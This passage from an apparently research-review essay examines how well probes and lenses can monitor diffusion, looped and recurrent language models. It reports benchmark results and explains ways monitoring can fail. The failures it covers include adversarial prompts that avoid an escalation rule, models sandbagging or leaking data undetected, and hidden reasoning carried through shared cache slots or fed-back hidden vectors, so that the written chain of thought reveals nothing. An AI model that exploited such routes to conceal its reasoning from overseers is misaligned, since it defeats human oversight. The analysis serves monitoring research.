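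The rule works because the linear probe makes more mistakes on runs with many hesitation steps. Liu and colleagues measure this by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful prompts that the monitor flags). They calculate F1 separately for harmful and harmless prompts and average the two. On LLaDA-8B-Instruct, the linear probe's average F1 was about 90 for runs with no hesitation steps and between 55 and 77, depending on τ, for runs with the most.

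Liu and colleagues also counted the steps at which the model's token predictions had high entropy or low confidence. Runs with many such steps were harder for the probe too, but its F1 fell only to between 75 and 80. As they note, the drop is probably smaller because the margin measures distance from the probe's decision boundary, while entropy has no connection to the probe. "Hesitation" is a slightly misleading name, because a vector near the boundary may mean that the model is close to switching between refusing and complying, or only that a linear probe separates that kind of prompt badly.

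Adversarial prompts, which are written to get past safety checks, are more likely than other prompts to cause hesitation. They make up about 47% of the WildGuardMix dataset, but 64% to 88% of the prompts that the monitor sent to the larger probe. However, Liu and colleagues point out that an attacker who knew the rule could avoid the larger probe by writing prompts that produce few hesitation steps.

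### Scores, cost and unfamiliar prompts

Liu and colleagues tested four LLaDA models, three with 8 billion parameters and LLaDA-2.0-mini with 16 billion. They didn't test Dream. Six of the eight baselines were versions of a linear probe and a small neural network, each using either the last step alone, the average of all steps, or a majority vote over the steps. The other two were larger networks that processed the steps as a sequence.

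The table gives F1 scores when training and test prompts came from the same dataset. For D²-Monitor, it shows the better of two versions, which differ in the type of larger probe.

| Model | WildGuardMix, best baseline | WildGuardMix, D²-Monitor | ToxicChat, best baseline | ToxicChat, D²-Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B-Base | 87.2 | 89.1 | 86.3 | 88.3 |
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 87.9 | 89.5 | 87.6 | 90.3 |
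| LLaDA-1.5 | 88.0 | 89.4 | 87.8 | 90.4 |
| LLaDA-2.0-mini | 80.8 | 83.5 | 83.9 | 87.4 |

The improvement is consistent but small. On WildGuardMix with LLaDA-8B-Instruct, the version with the simpler, larger probe caught 84.9% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 6.4% of harmless ones.

The monitor's main advantage is efficiency. It uses at most 0.93 million parameters per prompt on average, about 0.01% of an 8-billion-parameter model. The simpler version needs fewer than a million arithmetic operations per prompt, compared with at least 35 million for either of the sequence networks.

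Liu and colleagues also compared D²-Monitor with Llama-Guard-3-1B, a 1.12-billion-parameter language model that reads only the text of the prompt. After fine-tuning on the same data, Llama Guard scored 89.9 on WildGuardMix and 90.4 on ToxicChat, about the same as D²-Monitor on LLaDA-8B-Instruct. Llama Guard did better on unfamiliar prompts. When both had trained on WildGuardMix, it scored 80.4 on ToxicChat and 74.5 on a third dataset, OpenAI-Moderation, while D²-Monitor scored 75.3 and 70.5. D²-Monitor would probably have scored even lower if Liu and colleagues hadn't retuned τ and λ on labelled prompts from each new dataset. An operator facing a new kind of attack wouldn't have such prompts.

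Llama Guard can do equally well without seeing any of the denoising, which also indicates that the test depends little on it. Averaging over all steps instead of reading only the last one raised the linear probe's F1 on WildGuardMix by 1.0 to 3.3 points for three models and lowered it by 0.5 points for the fourth. None of the baselines reads only the first step, so we can't tell whether later steps add information about the request or averaging just reduces measurement noise.

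### Predicting wrong answers

A label that describes the output is a better test of whether a probe can follow what the model does. In the student workshop paper *Probing Functional Correctness in Diffusion Language Models*, Chiu and Liu (2026) trained linear probes to predict whether the final answer would be right. They ran LLaDA-8B-Instruct and Dream-7B-Instruct for 128 denoising steps and saved every layer's hidden vectors at seven points along the way. The tasks were to produce JSON that fits a given format, solve school mathematics problems, write short Python functions and answer multiple-choice science questions. Each task had an automatic check, such as running the code.

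| Task | Examples | AUROC at step 0 | AUROC late in denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 272 | 0.78–0.80 | about 0.04 higher |
| School mathematics | 1,319 | 0.67–0.71 | 0.78–0.82 |
| Python functions | 257 | 0.75–0.76 | 0.84–0.87 |
| Science questions | 1,172 | 0.61–0.67 | 0.71–0.75 |

At step 0, when the model has processed the prompt but every output position is still blank, the probe already predicts success better than chance. This early signal probably reflects mostly how difficult the prompt is, rather than an answer the model has already worked out. Chiu and Liu also probed Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary autoregressive model that took no part in producing the answers. From Qwen's hidden vector at the end of the prompt, a probe predicted the diffusion models' successes about as well as the step-0 probe on three of the tasks and slightly less well on JSON.

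A second check supports the same conclusion. For each JSON prompt, Chiu and Liu started five runs with different random seeds, used the probe to score them at step 1, and finished only the best-scoring one. This didn't improve accuracy. The probe's scores predicted which prompts were hard, but not which run on the same prompt would succeed. A monitor for misbehaviour would often need to distinguish between runs on the same prompt, because a model may behave well in one and badly in another.

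Between step 0 and the end of denoising, AUROC rose by 0.08 to 0.11 on mathematics, code and science. Difficulty visible in the prompt can't explain that rise. But much of the answer is already written by the later steps, so the probe may be detecting mistakes that anyone could see by reading the draft. Chiu and Liu partly address this with a classifier that sees only simple features of the finished text, such as its length and format. The probe beat it in seven of eight comparisons, and by 0.12 on average across all eight. They didn't compare the probe with a language model reading the same drafts, which would show whether an overseer gains anything from the hidden activations.

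Chiu and Liu describe the rise as unique to diffusion models, but their probe on Qwen read only the end of the prompt. A probe that read Qwen's vectors after Qwen had written half of its working might improve in the same way. They concede that they can't separate the effect of diffusion from the effect of refining an answer over many passes.

They also simulated a practical use, abandoning a run once the probe was more than 80% confident that the run would fail. The probe classified 66.5% to 79.6% of outputs correctly, depending on the model and task. On science questions with Dream, it was right 75.9% of the time, hardly better than the 74.5% from assuming that every answer is correct.

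An operator may have to choose which layer to probe separately for each model. The most informative layers in LLaDA were usually 22 to 28 of 33. In Dream they were mostly 15 to 25 of 29, but on JSON they shifted to layers 4 to 7 later in denoising. Chiu and Liu suggest that the models might differ because Dream's developers started from Qwen2.5's weights (*Dream 7B*, 2025). The choice of layer hardly mattered in D²-Monitor, where F1 varied by about half a point across four layers of LLaDA-8B-Instruct between 20 and 32. No comparable test exists for Dream.

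### Why hidden intent is a different target

Both studies show that linear probes that need little compute can extract useful information from a masked diffusion model while it is still generating. But suppose a user asks for a function that sorts customer records, and the model writes one that passes every test but also sends the records to an outside server. Neither probe would flag the leak, even if it worked perfectly, because D²-Monitor would classify the request as harmless and Chiu and Liu's probe would classify the code as correct.

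A correctness probe might flag an answer that a model deliberately got wrong to hide its abilities, but it couldn't distinguish this from an honest mistake, because both are labeled incorrect. The probe also produces only one number per step, so an overseer would need another way to find out why a run went wrong.

Training a probe for hidden intent would require labelled runs in which a model pursued a concealed aim and similar runs in which it did not. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which linear probes detected deception in autoregressive models, so the approach might work. Neither they nor Chiu and Liu tested such a probe on a diffusion model. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) study something closer to hidden intent, namely whether models that reason in latent vectors relied on a planted hint.

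### Using the predictions that the sampler discards

Token predictions between steps also contain safety information, and an overseer can read them without training a probe. *Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi et al., 2026) traced these predictions in LLaDA and Dream as the models responded to harmful prompts. Signs of refusal were concentrated in the early denoising steps and at the start of the response, and the tokens the sampler committed early strongly influenced whether the model refused. The draft text alone is least informative at this stage. A word such as "Sorry" could be a strong candidate for several steps without ever appearing in the draft.

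Wang and colleagues use this signal in a sampler that commits a refusal early if it persists over the first steps. This made attacks succeed less often and largely preserved the models' usefulness. An operator could log the same signal and flag runs in which a likely refusal disappeared.

A monitor's timing matters if the operator wants to redirect the response. In one analysis in *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), attacks succeeded 59.3% of the time when the safety check came a quarter of the way through generation, and 76% when it came at the end. D²-Monitor's majority vote uses every step, so its result comes too late to redirect the response but in time to withhold the finished text.

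Several other detectors use the intermediate steps to look for hallucinations (false statements that the model presents as fact). TraceDet, which *DynHD* (2026) calls the pioneering work, predicts from a few informative steps that it selects. *DynHD* instead tracks how the evidence changes over the whole run, because a few steps can miss the trend. *DeMTS* (2026) treats the run as a set of time series and also models how the relations between tokens change. *TRE* (2026) proposes a detector that, unlike these, requires no training.

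As of October 2026, no published study appears to have used a language model to check the intermediate predictions of LLaDA or Dream for misbehaviour. The hinted questions that Engels and colleagues gave DiffusionGemma would suit such a test.

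## Huginn-3.5B and other looped models: looking for reasoning steps in repeated layers

A looped model produces no readable drafts between one token and the next, so an overseer has to decode its internal vectors to learn what it computed there. Most attempts to do this have used Huginn-3.5B, which Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*.

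### How Huginn works

Huginn has eight layers in three groups. Two opening layers, the prelude, turn the text so far into vectors. Four core layers run in a loop. Two closing layers, the coda, turn the result into probabilities for the next token. If P, R and C stand for the three groups and *r* is the number of loops, the calculation is:

e = P(text so far)

s₀ = random noise

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁) for each loop *i* from 1 to *r*

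next-token probabilities = C(sᵣ)

With 32 loops, the model computes 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers but stores only eight. The state s has 5,280 numbers at each position.

Every loop receives e again, so the state doesn't have to preserve the prompt. Geiping and colleagues chose this design and a random starting state so that the model would reach the same result wherever it began. This seems to have worked. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) added noise up to 50 times as large as the starting state, and Huginn refused requests and produced broken text about as often as without it.

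During training, the number of loops varied randomly around a mean of about 32, with occasional much larger values. The loss depended only on the prediction after the last loop, and gradients flowed back through only the last eight loops. Huginn was trained on about 800 billion tokens, few by current standards, and Geiping and colleagues call the model a proof of concept.

In an earlier, failed training run, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, and its predictions were equally good with one loop or 32. A looped architecture therefore doesn't guarantee that a model reasons in its loops. The released model does use its loops. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 0% with one loop and 34.8% with 32 when it could write out its working.

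### Orbits and sliders

Geiping and colleagues also plotted how the state at individual tokens moved from loop to loop, using the six directions in which it varied most. At many tokens, the state settled at a fixed point. At others it orbited, for example at the "3" in a problem that begins "Claire makes a 3 egg omelette". At a few it kept drifting in one direction. They call this pattern a slider and suggest the model could use it to count loops.

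The state took longest to settle at the important parts of a question. In an unsafe request, for example, it settled especially slowly around the word "wronged". The same patterns appeared from different random starting states, so they depend on the text.

These plots show that the loops treat tokens differently, but an overseer couldn't tell from an orbit what the model was computing. Standard transformers trained on arithmetic sometimes represent numbers with periodic patterns, and Geiping and colleagues think the orbits might serve a similar purpose. But they looked at only a few examples and didn't test whether disturbing an orbit changed the answer.

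### Looking for a 6 before a 7

In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to decode the reasoning steps. They gave Huginn 2,000 arithmetic questions with three one-digit numbers, such as 2 × 3 + 1. They used a system message and four worked examples to get it to give only the answer, so any intermediate result had to stay in the vectors. They ran 16 loops, for a total of 68 layers.

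After each layer, they decoded the vector at the last position of the prompt with two methods, the logit lens and the coda lens. The coda lens passes the vector through Huginn's two closing layers before the output stage. Both methods rank all 65,536 tokens in the vocabulary, with the most likely at rank 1.

For 2 × 3 + 1, the intermediate result is 6 and the answer is 7. If Huginn worked in steps, the 6 should approach rank 1 first and the 7 some loops later. If it didn't, the two might rise together. These ranks are invented:

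| Loop | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In steps: rank of "6" | 900 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| In steps: rank of "7" | 2,000 | 700 | 80 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Together: rank of "6" | 900 | 30 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Together: rank of "7" | 800 | 20 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

To test this, Lu and colleagues kept only the 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. On average, the tokens for both results rose quickly in the early loops, and the final result ranked above the intermediate one. This looks like the lower half of the table, and they conclude that there is little evidence of a latent chain of thought.

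The researchers describe the final answer as consistently ahead, but also report that the two tokens swapped places around loop 6 in most examples. They suggest that the model might be re-evaluating the answer in light of the intermediate result, but don't reach a conclusion.

The test could also have missed a 6 because Lu and colleagues read only the last position. Huginn could work out 2 × 3 at the position of the "3", and the last position could then collect the result through attention. A high rank for 6 also doesn't prove that Huginn computed it, because every digit should rise once the model is predicting a number. Lu and colleagues compared 6 with the token "the", which can't show whether 6 rose more than other digits. An unrelated digit such as 4 would have been a better control.

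### The same vector, read two ways

The readings also varied greatly by layer and decoder. After the fourth core layer, the logit lens gave words such as "unity", "friendships" and "impulse" for an arithmetic question, while the coda lens, applied to the same vector, gave 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2. After the first core layer, the logit lens instead gave mostly digits, and the coda lens gave "answer", "answers" and "clarification".

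An overseer using only the logit lens after the fourth layer might have concluded that Huginn wasn't doing arithmetic. To avoid these jumps, Lu and colleagues tracked the 6s and 7s with the logit lens at the third layer and the coda lens at the fourth. They also applied the logit lens to the other core layers and found no sign of steps there either.

Huginn's training probably explains why the coda lens works best after the fourth layer. The coda receives that layer's output whenever the loops stop, so training adapted each to the other. But the distribution of loop counts implies that fewer than 1% of training passes ended within six loops, so the coda was rarely trained on output from those early loops, where the 6 should have appeared first.

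Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, offer another reason for the jumps. In Huginn and two of the three other looped models they studied, each core layer settled at its own fixed point. After enough loops, Huginn's state therefore cycles through four different vectors instead of settling at one. A decoder that works at one point in the cycle may fail at the next, even though the model's prediction hasn't changed. So the swings that Lu and colleagues saw between layers needn't reflect any change in the model's reasoning.

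### More loops and written working

If Huginn did much of its reasoning in the loops, extra loops should make up for a missing CoT. Lu and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, again telling the model to give only the answer:

| Loops | Accuracy without written working |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3.11% |
| 8 | 4.47% |
| 16 | 4.78% |
| 32 | 4.93% |
| 64 | 4.70% |
| 128 | 4.93% |
| 256 | 4.62% |

With written working, Huginn scored 24.87% under strict marking and 38.13% under lenient marking. The loops improve each written step but can't replace the steps. This helps CoT monitoring for now, because Huginn has to write out its reasoning to solve problems of this difficulty.

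The failure to find steps in the vectors has three possible explanations. Huginn may not reason in steps within its loops. It may reason in steps, but in a form that the lenses can't decode. Or it may be too weak to have learned to reason this way, in which case the result might not carry over to better looped models.

### Is Huginn just too weak?

Huginn's weakness is enough to explain the GSM8K result, since it gets only about 5% of problems right without written working and so has almost no successful hidden reasoning to find. The result on the short sums is harder to interpret. Huginn answered only 19% of them correctly, so the 67 in the main test may include lucky guesses. The sums may also be so easy that the four core layers can multiply and add within a single loop, in which case one loop wouldn't correspond to one step.

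Other looped models can do long calculations without writing out intermediate steps. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small models on nested arithmetic problems where the answer is the remainder after division by 23. The models had to answer immediately. On the longest expressions, with 24 operations, a two-layer model looped six times got 78.0% right. The same model without loops got 7.5%, and an ordinary 12-layer model got 34.8%.

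If a lens fails to find reasoning steps only because the model reasons poorly, it should find them in a looped model that reasons well. *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout* (Lam-Muir, preprint, July 2026) tests such a model. It has only 30 million parameters and was trained on 2,000 made-up facts that link 200 entities by ten relations. Each question follows a chain of up to ten links, such as "who is the teacher of the neighbour of A?", and the model has to name the entity at the end.

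The correct answer reached rank 1 on 334 of 340 new questions. This took one loop for questions with one link and typically four for those with ten, so longer chains needed more computation. But by the criterion Lam-Muir had fixed in advance, the entities in the middle of the chain did not appear in the decoded vectors at any loop or chain length. The correct answer's lead over the best wrong answer typically improved by 6 to 10 logits in a single loop, far more than in an ordinary loop.

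The model almost always got the answer right, so weakness can't explain this failure. But it handled ten links in four loops, so it doesn't spend one loop on each link. It might take several links per loop, or combine relations in parallel and never represent some of the middle entities, even in an unreadable form. Zhu and colleagues prove that a simplified looped model can join short paths in a network into longer ones in parallel. The number of loops it needs to check whether two points are connected therefore grows only with the logarithm of the path length. An overseer who looked for each point on the path in order would be looking for steps that the model didn't take.

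The result comes from one author, one synthetic world and two training runs with the same random seed. It may also depend on how the model was trained. Lam-Muir cites another looped model, DiscoLoop, in which researchers could decode the middle entity in two-link questions, and notes that models trained to compress a written CoT into vectors also leave partly readable traces.

### A better lens for Huginn

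Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, got clearer readings from Huginn with the Jacobian lens, which interprets a vector by its estimated effect on a later one. They fitted several of these lenses to Huginn, each aimed at a different loop. The Jacobian lens also worked better than the logit lens on DiffusionGemma.

For the prompt "Fact: The capital city of the country famous for sushi is", the lens aimed at loop 4 ranked "Tokyo" first as early as loops 2 and 3. Lenses aimed at later loops also ranked it first, so the answer persisted through all 16 loops. But each lens worked only in the one or two loops before its target. Someone using a single lens aimed at the end would have seen "Tokyo" only at loops 14 and 15, and might have thought the model had only just produced the answer.

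This is good evidence that a tool can miss information in Huginn's state. It is weaker evidence of stepwise reasoning, because "Tokyo" is the word the model is about to write, while the intermediate step would be "Japan".

### Ouro and its prediction after every loop

A developer could avoid some of these problems by training the model to make a usable prediction after every loop. Zhu and colleagues, a team from ByteDance and several universities, trained Ouro this way, in versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. They used 7.7 trillion training tokens, almost ten times as many as Huginn's developers used, and report that Ouro matches ordinary models two to three times its size on most benchmarks.

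Ouro has no separate opening or closing layers. The 1.4-billion-parameter version runs all 24 of its layers four times, for a total of 96 layer passes. As *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) notes, a state from an earlier loop can go straight to the final normalisation and output matrix. The model's own output stage was trained on all four loops, so the overseer doesn't have to choose a decoder.

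After each loop, a small exit gate estimates the probability that the model should stop. Suppose it gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5 after the first three loops. The chance of stopping at loop 1 is 0.2, at loop 2 it is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and at loop 3 it is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2. The remaining 0.2 goes to loop 4. Training weights the prediction loss at each loop by the chance of stopping there and sums the results. It also rewards the gate for spreading the weights out, because otherwise nearly all the weight would shift to the last loop and the earlier predictions would get almost no training.

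Zhu and colleagues claim that, because of this training, the decoded prediction is a "faithful snapshot of what the model currently represents". They tested this by having the model judge whether pairs of questions from Quora meant the same thing. Across 1,000 pairs, the judgement after loop 2 matched the one after loop 3 on 55.1% and the one after loop 4 on 36.1%. Probes on the state at the end of one loop also didn't reliably predict the next loop's judgement. In Qwen3-4B-Thinking, an ordinary model that writes a CoT, a probe predicted the eventual answer with an AUROC of 0.99. They take this to mean that Qwen's written reasoning hardly affected its answer, while Ouro's loops do shape the result.

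The changes suggest that later loops do work that matters, but they don't establish that the predictions explain this work. Ouro's yes-or-no answers at loops 2 and 4 agreed only 36.1% of the time, whereas two coin tosses would agree half the time. Ouro therefore usually reversed its loop-2 answer, possibly because loop 2 leans towards "yes" and loop 4 towards "no", whatever the question. An overseer who read all four predictions would see the reversal but no reason for it. Zhu and colleagues define faithfulness by whether changing an intermediate state changes the answer, and say that they couldn't run that test.

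The reversals also make one of Zhu and colleagues' safety proposals harder to rely on. They suggest screening an early loop's prediction for harmful content before the user sees any text, because the early predictions are "well-aligned" with the final one, but on the Quora pairs they clearly weren't. They also found that the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro separates harmful prompts from harmless ones better in later loops, so an early check would be less able to tell them apart.

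On ordinary text, Ouro's early predictions are much more stable. Olszowiec and colleagues tested eight looped models from four families, with 1.3 to 3.5 billion parameters, and recorded the loop after which the top prediction for each token stopped changing. In six of them, including all four versions of Ouro, 76% to 89% of the tokens in an answer were final after loop 1. In Huginn, only 33% were final after loop 1, and it took 8 to 11 of the 16 loops they ran to reach 90%.

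The tokens that later loops change matter a great deal. Even if 89% of tokens are final after the first loop, later loops still change 11 tokens in a 100-token answer. Zhu and colleagues report that the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro-Thinking, which loops and also writes a CoT, scored 2.2% on a set of olympiad problems with one loop and 71.6% with four. A monitor that can't check every token could focus on those whose predictions changed.

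Researchers disagree about whether loops do more work on harder problems, as one might expect if the loops carried out reasoning steps. Wang and Reid find that both Huginn and Ouro settle later on harder tasks. Olszowiec and colleagues found almost no difference in how often the top prediction changed across competition problems from the easiest level to the hardest. The exception was Huginn on arithmetic, where the average number of changes per token rose from 1.3 to 1.7 as the numbers grew from one digit to three. They point out that earlier studies compared different types of task or used synthetic ones, so some of the apparent effect of difficulty may come from the type of task.

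### What the output stage doesn't show

Predictions made after every loop can still leave out part of the model's state. Sharma and Vu (2026), in *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough*, call this the readout blind spot. Training on a prediction directly controls only the part of the state that the output stage uses, but the next loop may also use other parts.

Their example is the size of the state vector. The output stage usually normalises the vector first, which removes its size and keeps its direction. The vectors (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become about (0.85, 1.13), so they give identical predictions. Suppose the next loop adds (2, −1) to each, making (5, 3) and (32, 39). The first vector has turned so far that its first entry is now the larger one, while the second has hardly turned. Two states that looked the same to the overseer can therefore lead to different predictions one loop later.

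Sharma and Vu trained looped models of 44 and 129 million parameters on Wikipedia text, with four loops and a loss computed after each loop. When the output stage normalised the final vector, the vector's average size grew to 39,207 in the smaller model and 56,051 in the larger one. Without normalisation, the average sizes were only 44 and 77.

They found no reasoning hidden in the size of the state. When they reset the size to its loop-1 value after every later loop, the prediction loss barely changed. Huginn and Ouro also normalise their states inside the loop, which should prevent this kind of growth, and an overseer could easily record the size anyway. Still, the result undermines the argument that training with a loss at every loop ensures that the decoded prediction faithfully reflects the state. A model could in principle keep more useful information in some other part of the state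 that the output stage ignores.

Ouro itself provides some evidence of this. Later tokens attend to the activations stored for earlier ones. To save memory, Zhu and colleagues tried keeping the activations from only one loop while the model wrote its answer. Accuracy on GSM8K was 78.85% when they kept the last loop's activations, about the same as with all four, but fell to 18.73% when they kept the first loop's. Since most predicted tokens don't change after loop 1, the later loops probably add information that helps with later tokens without changing the current prediction. Part of the drop may also come from giving later loops activations unlike those they received in training.

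### What an empty reading rules out

The evidence rules out the easiest case for an overseer, in which Huginn's loops contain a CoT that standard lenses can decode into words. Huginn is also very unlikely to solve school mathematics problems in its loops when it can't write out its steps, since it gets hardly any of them right then.

An empty reading could mean that there were no steps or that the lenses missed them. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this about their own results. Weakness can't explain an empty reading in Lam-Muir's model, but the other two explanations remain possible. An overseer therefore shouldn't treat an empty reading as a sign that no multi-step computation took place, especially in a model that answers hard questions correctly without writing out its reasoning.

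Lu and colleagues suggest activation patching as a next step. An experimenter would run Huginn on 2 × 3 + 1 and on 2 × 4 + 1, then copy part of the state from the second run into the first. If the answer changed from 7 to 9, that part would contain the product or something that determines it, even if no lens could read it. To check that the part didn't just contain a copy of the 4 from the prompt, the experimenter could patch the first run from 1 × 8 + 5 instead, which has the same product but a different sum. If the patched part held only the product, the answer would again be 9.

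This test is harder than usual on Huginn because the model receives the prompt again in every loop, so later loops might undo the change. The experimenter would probably have to repeat the patch over several loops. The test also requires a model that reliably gets such sums right, and Huginn doesn't.

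## Recurrent models that carry hidden state from token to token

A looped model can compute for longer than an ordinary one before it writes a token, but capping the number of loops should also cap its hidden reasoning if only the written token returns to the first loop. Some designs also return hidden vectors, so their hidden computation can continue for as long as the model keeps writing.

### When a limit on loops limits hidden depth

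If a model runs its whole stack of layers *r* times per token, its opaque serial depth is about *r* times that of a single pass. A 60-layer model with four loops runs 240 layers in sequence between one written token and the next. Sheffield and colleagues point out that looping doesn't have to make a model deeper than usual, since a developer could replace a 120-layer model with two loops of a 60-layer one. But they also think that even doubling depth through looping would match years of ordinary growth in depth.

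Huginn loops only four of its eight layers, so ten loops give 2 + 4 × 10 + 2 = 44 layers, 5.5 times as many as one loop. This limit is the same for every token. Later tokens can use the hidden results of earlier ones, but not in a loop earlier than the one that produced them. If the model works out a number in loop 3 of one token, it can use that number in loop 4 of the next token, with seven loops left. To use the number in all ten loops, the model has to write it down.

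### How a shared cache breaks the limit

In each attention layer, every position has a key and a value, two vectors computed from its hidden state. The layer compares a query from the new token with the earlier keys and averages the corresponding values, weighting better matches more heavily. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't normally change, so the program stores them in a key-value cache instead of recalculating them.

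A looped model normally stores a separate set of keys and values for each layer in each loop. With 32 loops, Huginn's four core layers need 128 sets per token. To save memory, Geiping and colleagues tried having the loops share a smaller number of slots, *k*. Loop *i* reads and writes slot *i* mod *k*, so later loops overwrite what earlier ones stored. This works without retraining because every loop uses the same weights to compute its keys and values. On MTBench, a conversation benchmark, Huginn scored 5.86 with four slots and 5.63 in the standard setup.

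Suppose a model runs ten loops per token and has five slots. Loop 6 overwrites the slot of loop 1, loop 7 overwrites the slot of loop 2, and so on, so when the model finishes a token, the slots hold the results of loops 6 to 10. Loop 1 of the next token reads the previous token's loop 6 result from the first slot, and the model can continue that calculation with all ten loops still available. By loop 6 of this token, the calculation is five loops further on, and the model stores the result in the same slot for the token after that.

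This table counts the loops on the longest hidden path:

| Token | After its loop 1 | After its loop 6 | After its loop 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| 2nd | 6 | 11 | 15 |
| 3rd | 11 | 16 | 20 |
| 100th | 496 | 501 | 505 |

With shared slots, the path to the *n*th token can run through 5*n* + 5 loops. For the 100th token, that is 505 loops, or 2,024 layers in a model with Huginn's layers. Without sharing, every row would be the same as the first, and the path would stay at 44 layers. Sheffield and colleagues likewise conclude that depth in this variant grows linearly with the number of tokens.

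A smaller cache makes the path longer. With 32 loops and four slots, loop 1 reads the result of loop 29, so each token adds 28 loops instead of five. But the path should grow only while the model is generating text. When a model processes a prompt, it normally runs loop 1 on all positions together, then loop 2 on all of them, so the cache contains no results from late loops when loop 1 runs.

The CoT would then no longer have to contain the reasoning. With shared slots, intermediate results return to the first loop through the cache instead of the text, and any written token starts the next round. Suppose a problem takes 50 dependent steps and each loop does one. With separate slots, a ten-loop model would have to write intermediate results at least four times. With shared slots, it could write "Let me think about this before I answer" and give the answer as the ninth word, after 50 loops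 in sequence (counting each word as one token), and a monitor reading the text would learn nothing about the calculation.

### What Huginn's released settings allow

Huginn's loops don't share cache slots by default. The model card, tomg-group-umd's *huginn 0125*, explains that the model needs its own type of cache because later loops would otherwise overwrite the entries of earlier ones. Users can turn on sharing with a setting such as "compress-s16", where the number sets the cache size.

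Two other options might carry late results back to early loops. One lets the model stop looping early on easy tokens. A later token may then need a cache entry that doesn't exist, so it uses the deepest one available. If the model does this only to fill gaps, results from a later loop can't reach an earlier one. If loop 1 always used the deepest entry, each token could add almost a full set of loops.

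The other option starts a token's first loop from the previous token's final state instead of from random noise. In principle, each token then adds a full set of loops to the computation carried through the hidden state. Geiping and colleagues found that this saved one or two loops per token on average, so the model does benefit from the old state. But they designed Huginn to reach the same result from any starting point, so much of the information carried over may fade within a few loops.

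As of late 2026, no published study appears to have found a model using such a path to hide its reasoning. Huginn is unlikely to do so, because its developers trained it without shared slots or inherited states, and nothing rewarded it for using them. A model that went through reinforcement learning with sharing switched on would have more opportunity to learn to use results that survive in the cache. To rule this out, an outsider would need to know the number of loops and which cache entries each loop can read.

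Cache sharing mainly saves memory. It doesn't let a model remember anything beyond its context window or keep learning, so developers have stronger reasons to adopt designs that deliberately pass hidden state forward.

### Full-bandwidth transformers

*Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes one such design, which needs no loops. An ordinary model with a vocabulary of 100,352 tokens sends at most 17 bits back to its first layer with each token it writes. The paper's model also sends back its last hidden vector, which has 1,536 entries, or about 24,600 bits at 16 bits per entry.

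The input for the next token combines the two:

input = (W_H × h) ⊙ σ(W_G × e)

Here h is the hidden vector from the previous step and e is the vector of the token just written. W_H and W_G are learned matrices, σ squeezes each entry to between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two parts entry by entry. If the first part is (2, −1, 4) and the second is (0.9, 0.5, 0.1), the input is (1.8, −0.5, 0.4). The hidden vector supplies the content, and the token controls how much of each entry gets through. Wang and colleagues chose this formula partly because they thought a simple sum might let the model ignore the hidden vector, although a small test showed no sign of that.

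The model has 24 layers, so over 1,000 tokens a hidden path can run through 24,000 layers. Wang and colleagues note that the feedback doesn't increase the serial depth of generation asymptotically. That is true of total depth, since an ordinary 24-layer model also runs 24,000 layers to write 1,000 tokens. But in the ordinary model, the path passes through a readable token every 24 layers, while here the hidden vector bypasses the token. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes CoT monitoring harder and suggest replacing it with probes on the hidden vectors.

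They trained models with a billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens. The table shows percentage scores after instruction tuning for their most heavily trained model and for two ordinary ones. GSM8K and MATH-500 are mathematics tests. HumanEval and MBPP are coding tests on which a model gets three attempts.

| Test | Ordinary, 400 billion tokens | Feedback off | Feedback on | Feedback on, prompt processed twice | Ordinary, 1 trillion tokens |
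|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.39 | 68.08 | 70.74 | 73.09 | 70.13 |
| MATH-500 | 46.40 | 45.40 | 49.00 | 48.80 | 47.40 |
| HumanEval | 44.85 | 45.69 | 46.35 | 48.77 | 50.01 |
| MBPP | 40.28 | 40.23 | 41.36 | 42.34 | 41.93 |

The new design has an unfair advantage in the comparison with the first column, because its training took about 1.5 times as much compute for the same number of tokens. The gains are modest, and it's unclear whether they would hold in larger models. But feedback adds less than 1% to the compute needed to generate a token. The first three-quarters of training is ordinary, so a developer could add the feedback late in a run.

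An operator can also stop the model from carrying hidden state between tokens. This lowers the scores in the table by 0.7 to 3.6 points and again makes the written token the only route back to the first layer. That might be a reasonable trade-off for sensitive requests.

Before instruction tuning, the model often wrote shorter solutions with feedback on, which is expected if it kept some intermediate results in the hidden vector. The effect was weaker after tuning. Wang and colleagues suspect the tuning examples weakened it because they came from models that write everything out. They suggest that training the model on its own outputs might keep the solutions short. Such training would worry an overseer because it could teach the model to leave steps out of its text.

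One of their engineering tests gives some evidence that the model makes little use of its long hidden path. To rebuild the key-value cache from saved text without replaying the tokens one at a time, they ran the model over the whole text several times, processing all positions in parallel and passing each position's final vector to the next position in the following pass. With three passes, a hidden result can return to the first layer only twice. Yet three passes reproduced the cache to within about 1.2% and gave the same most likely next token at 99.88% of positions. The model's state therefore seems to depend mostly on the text and a few recent hidden vectors.

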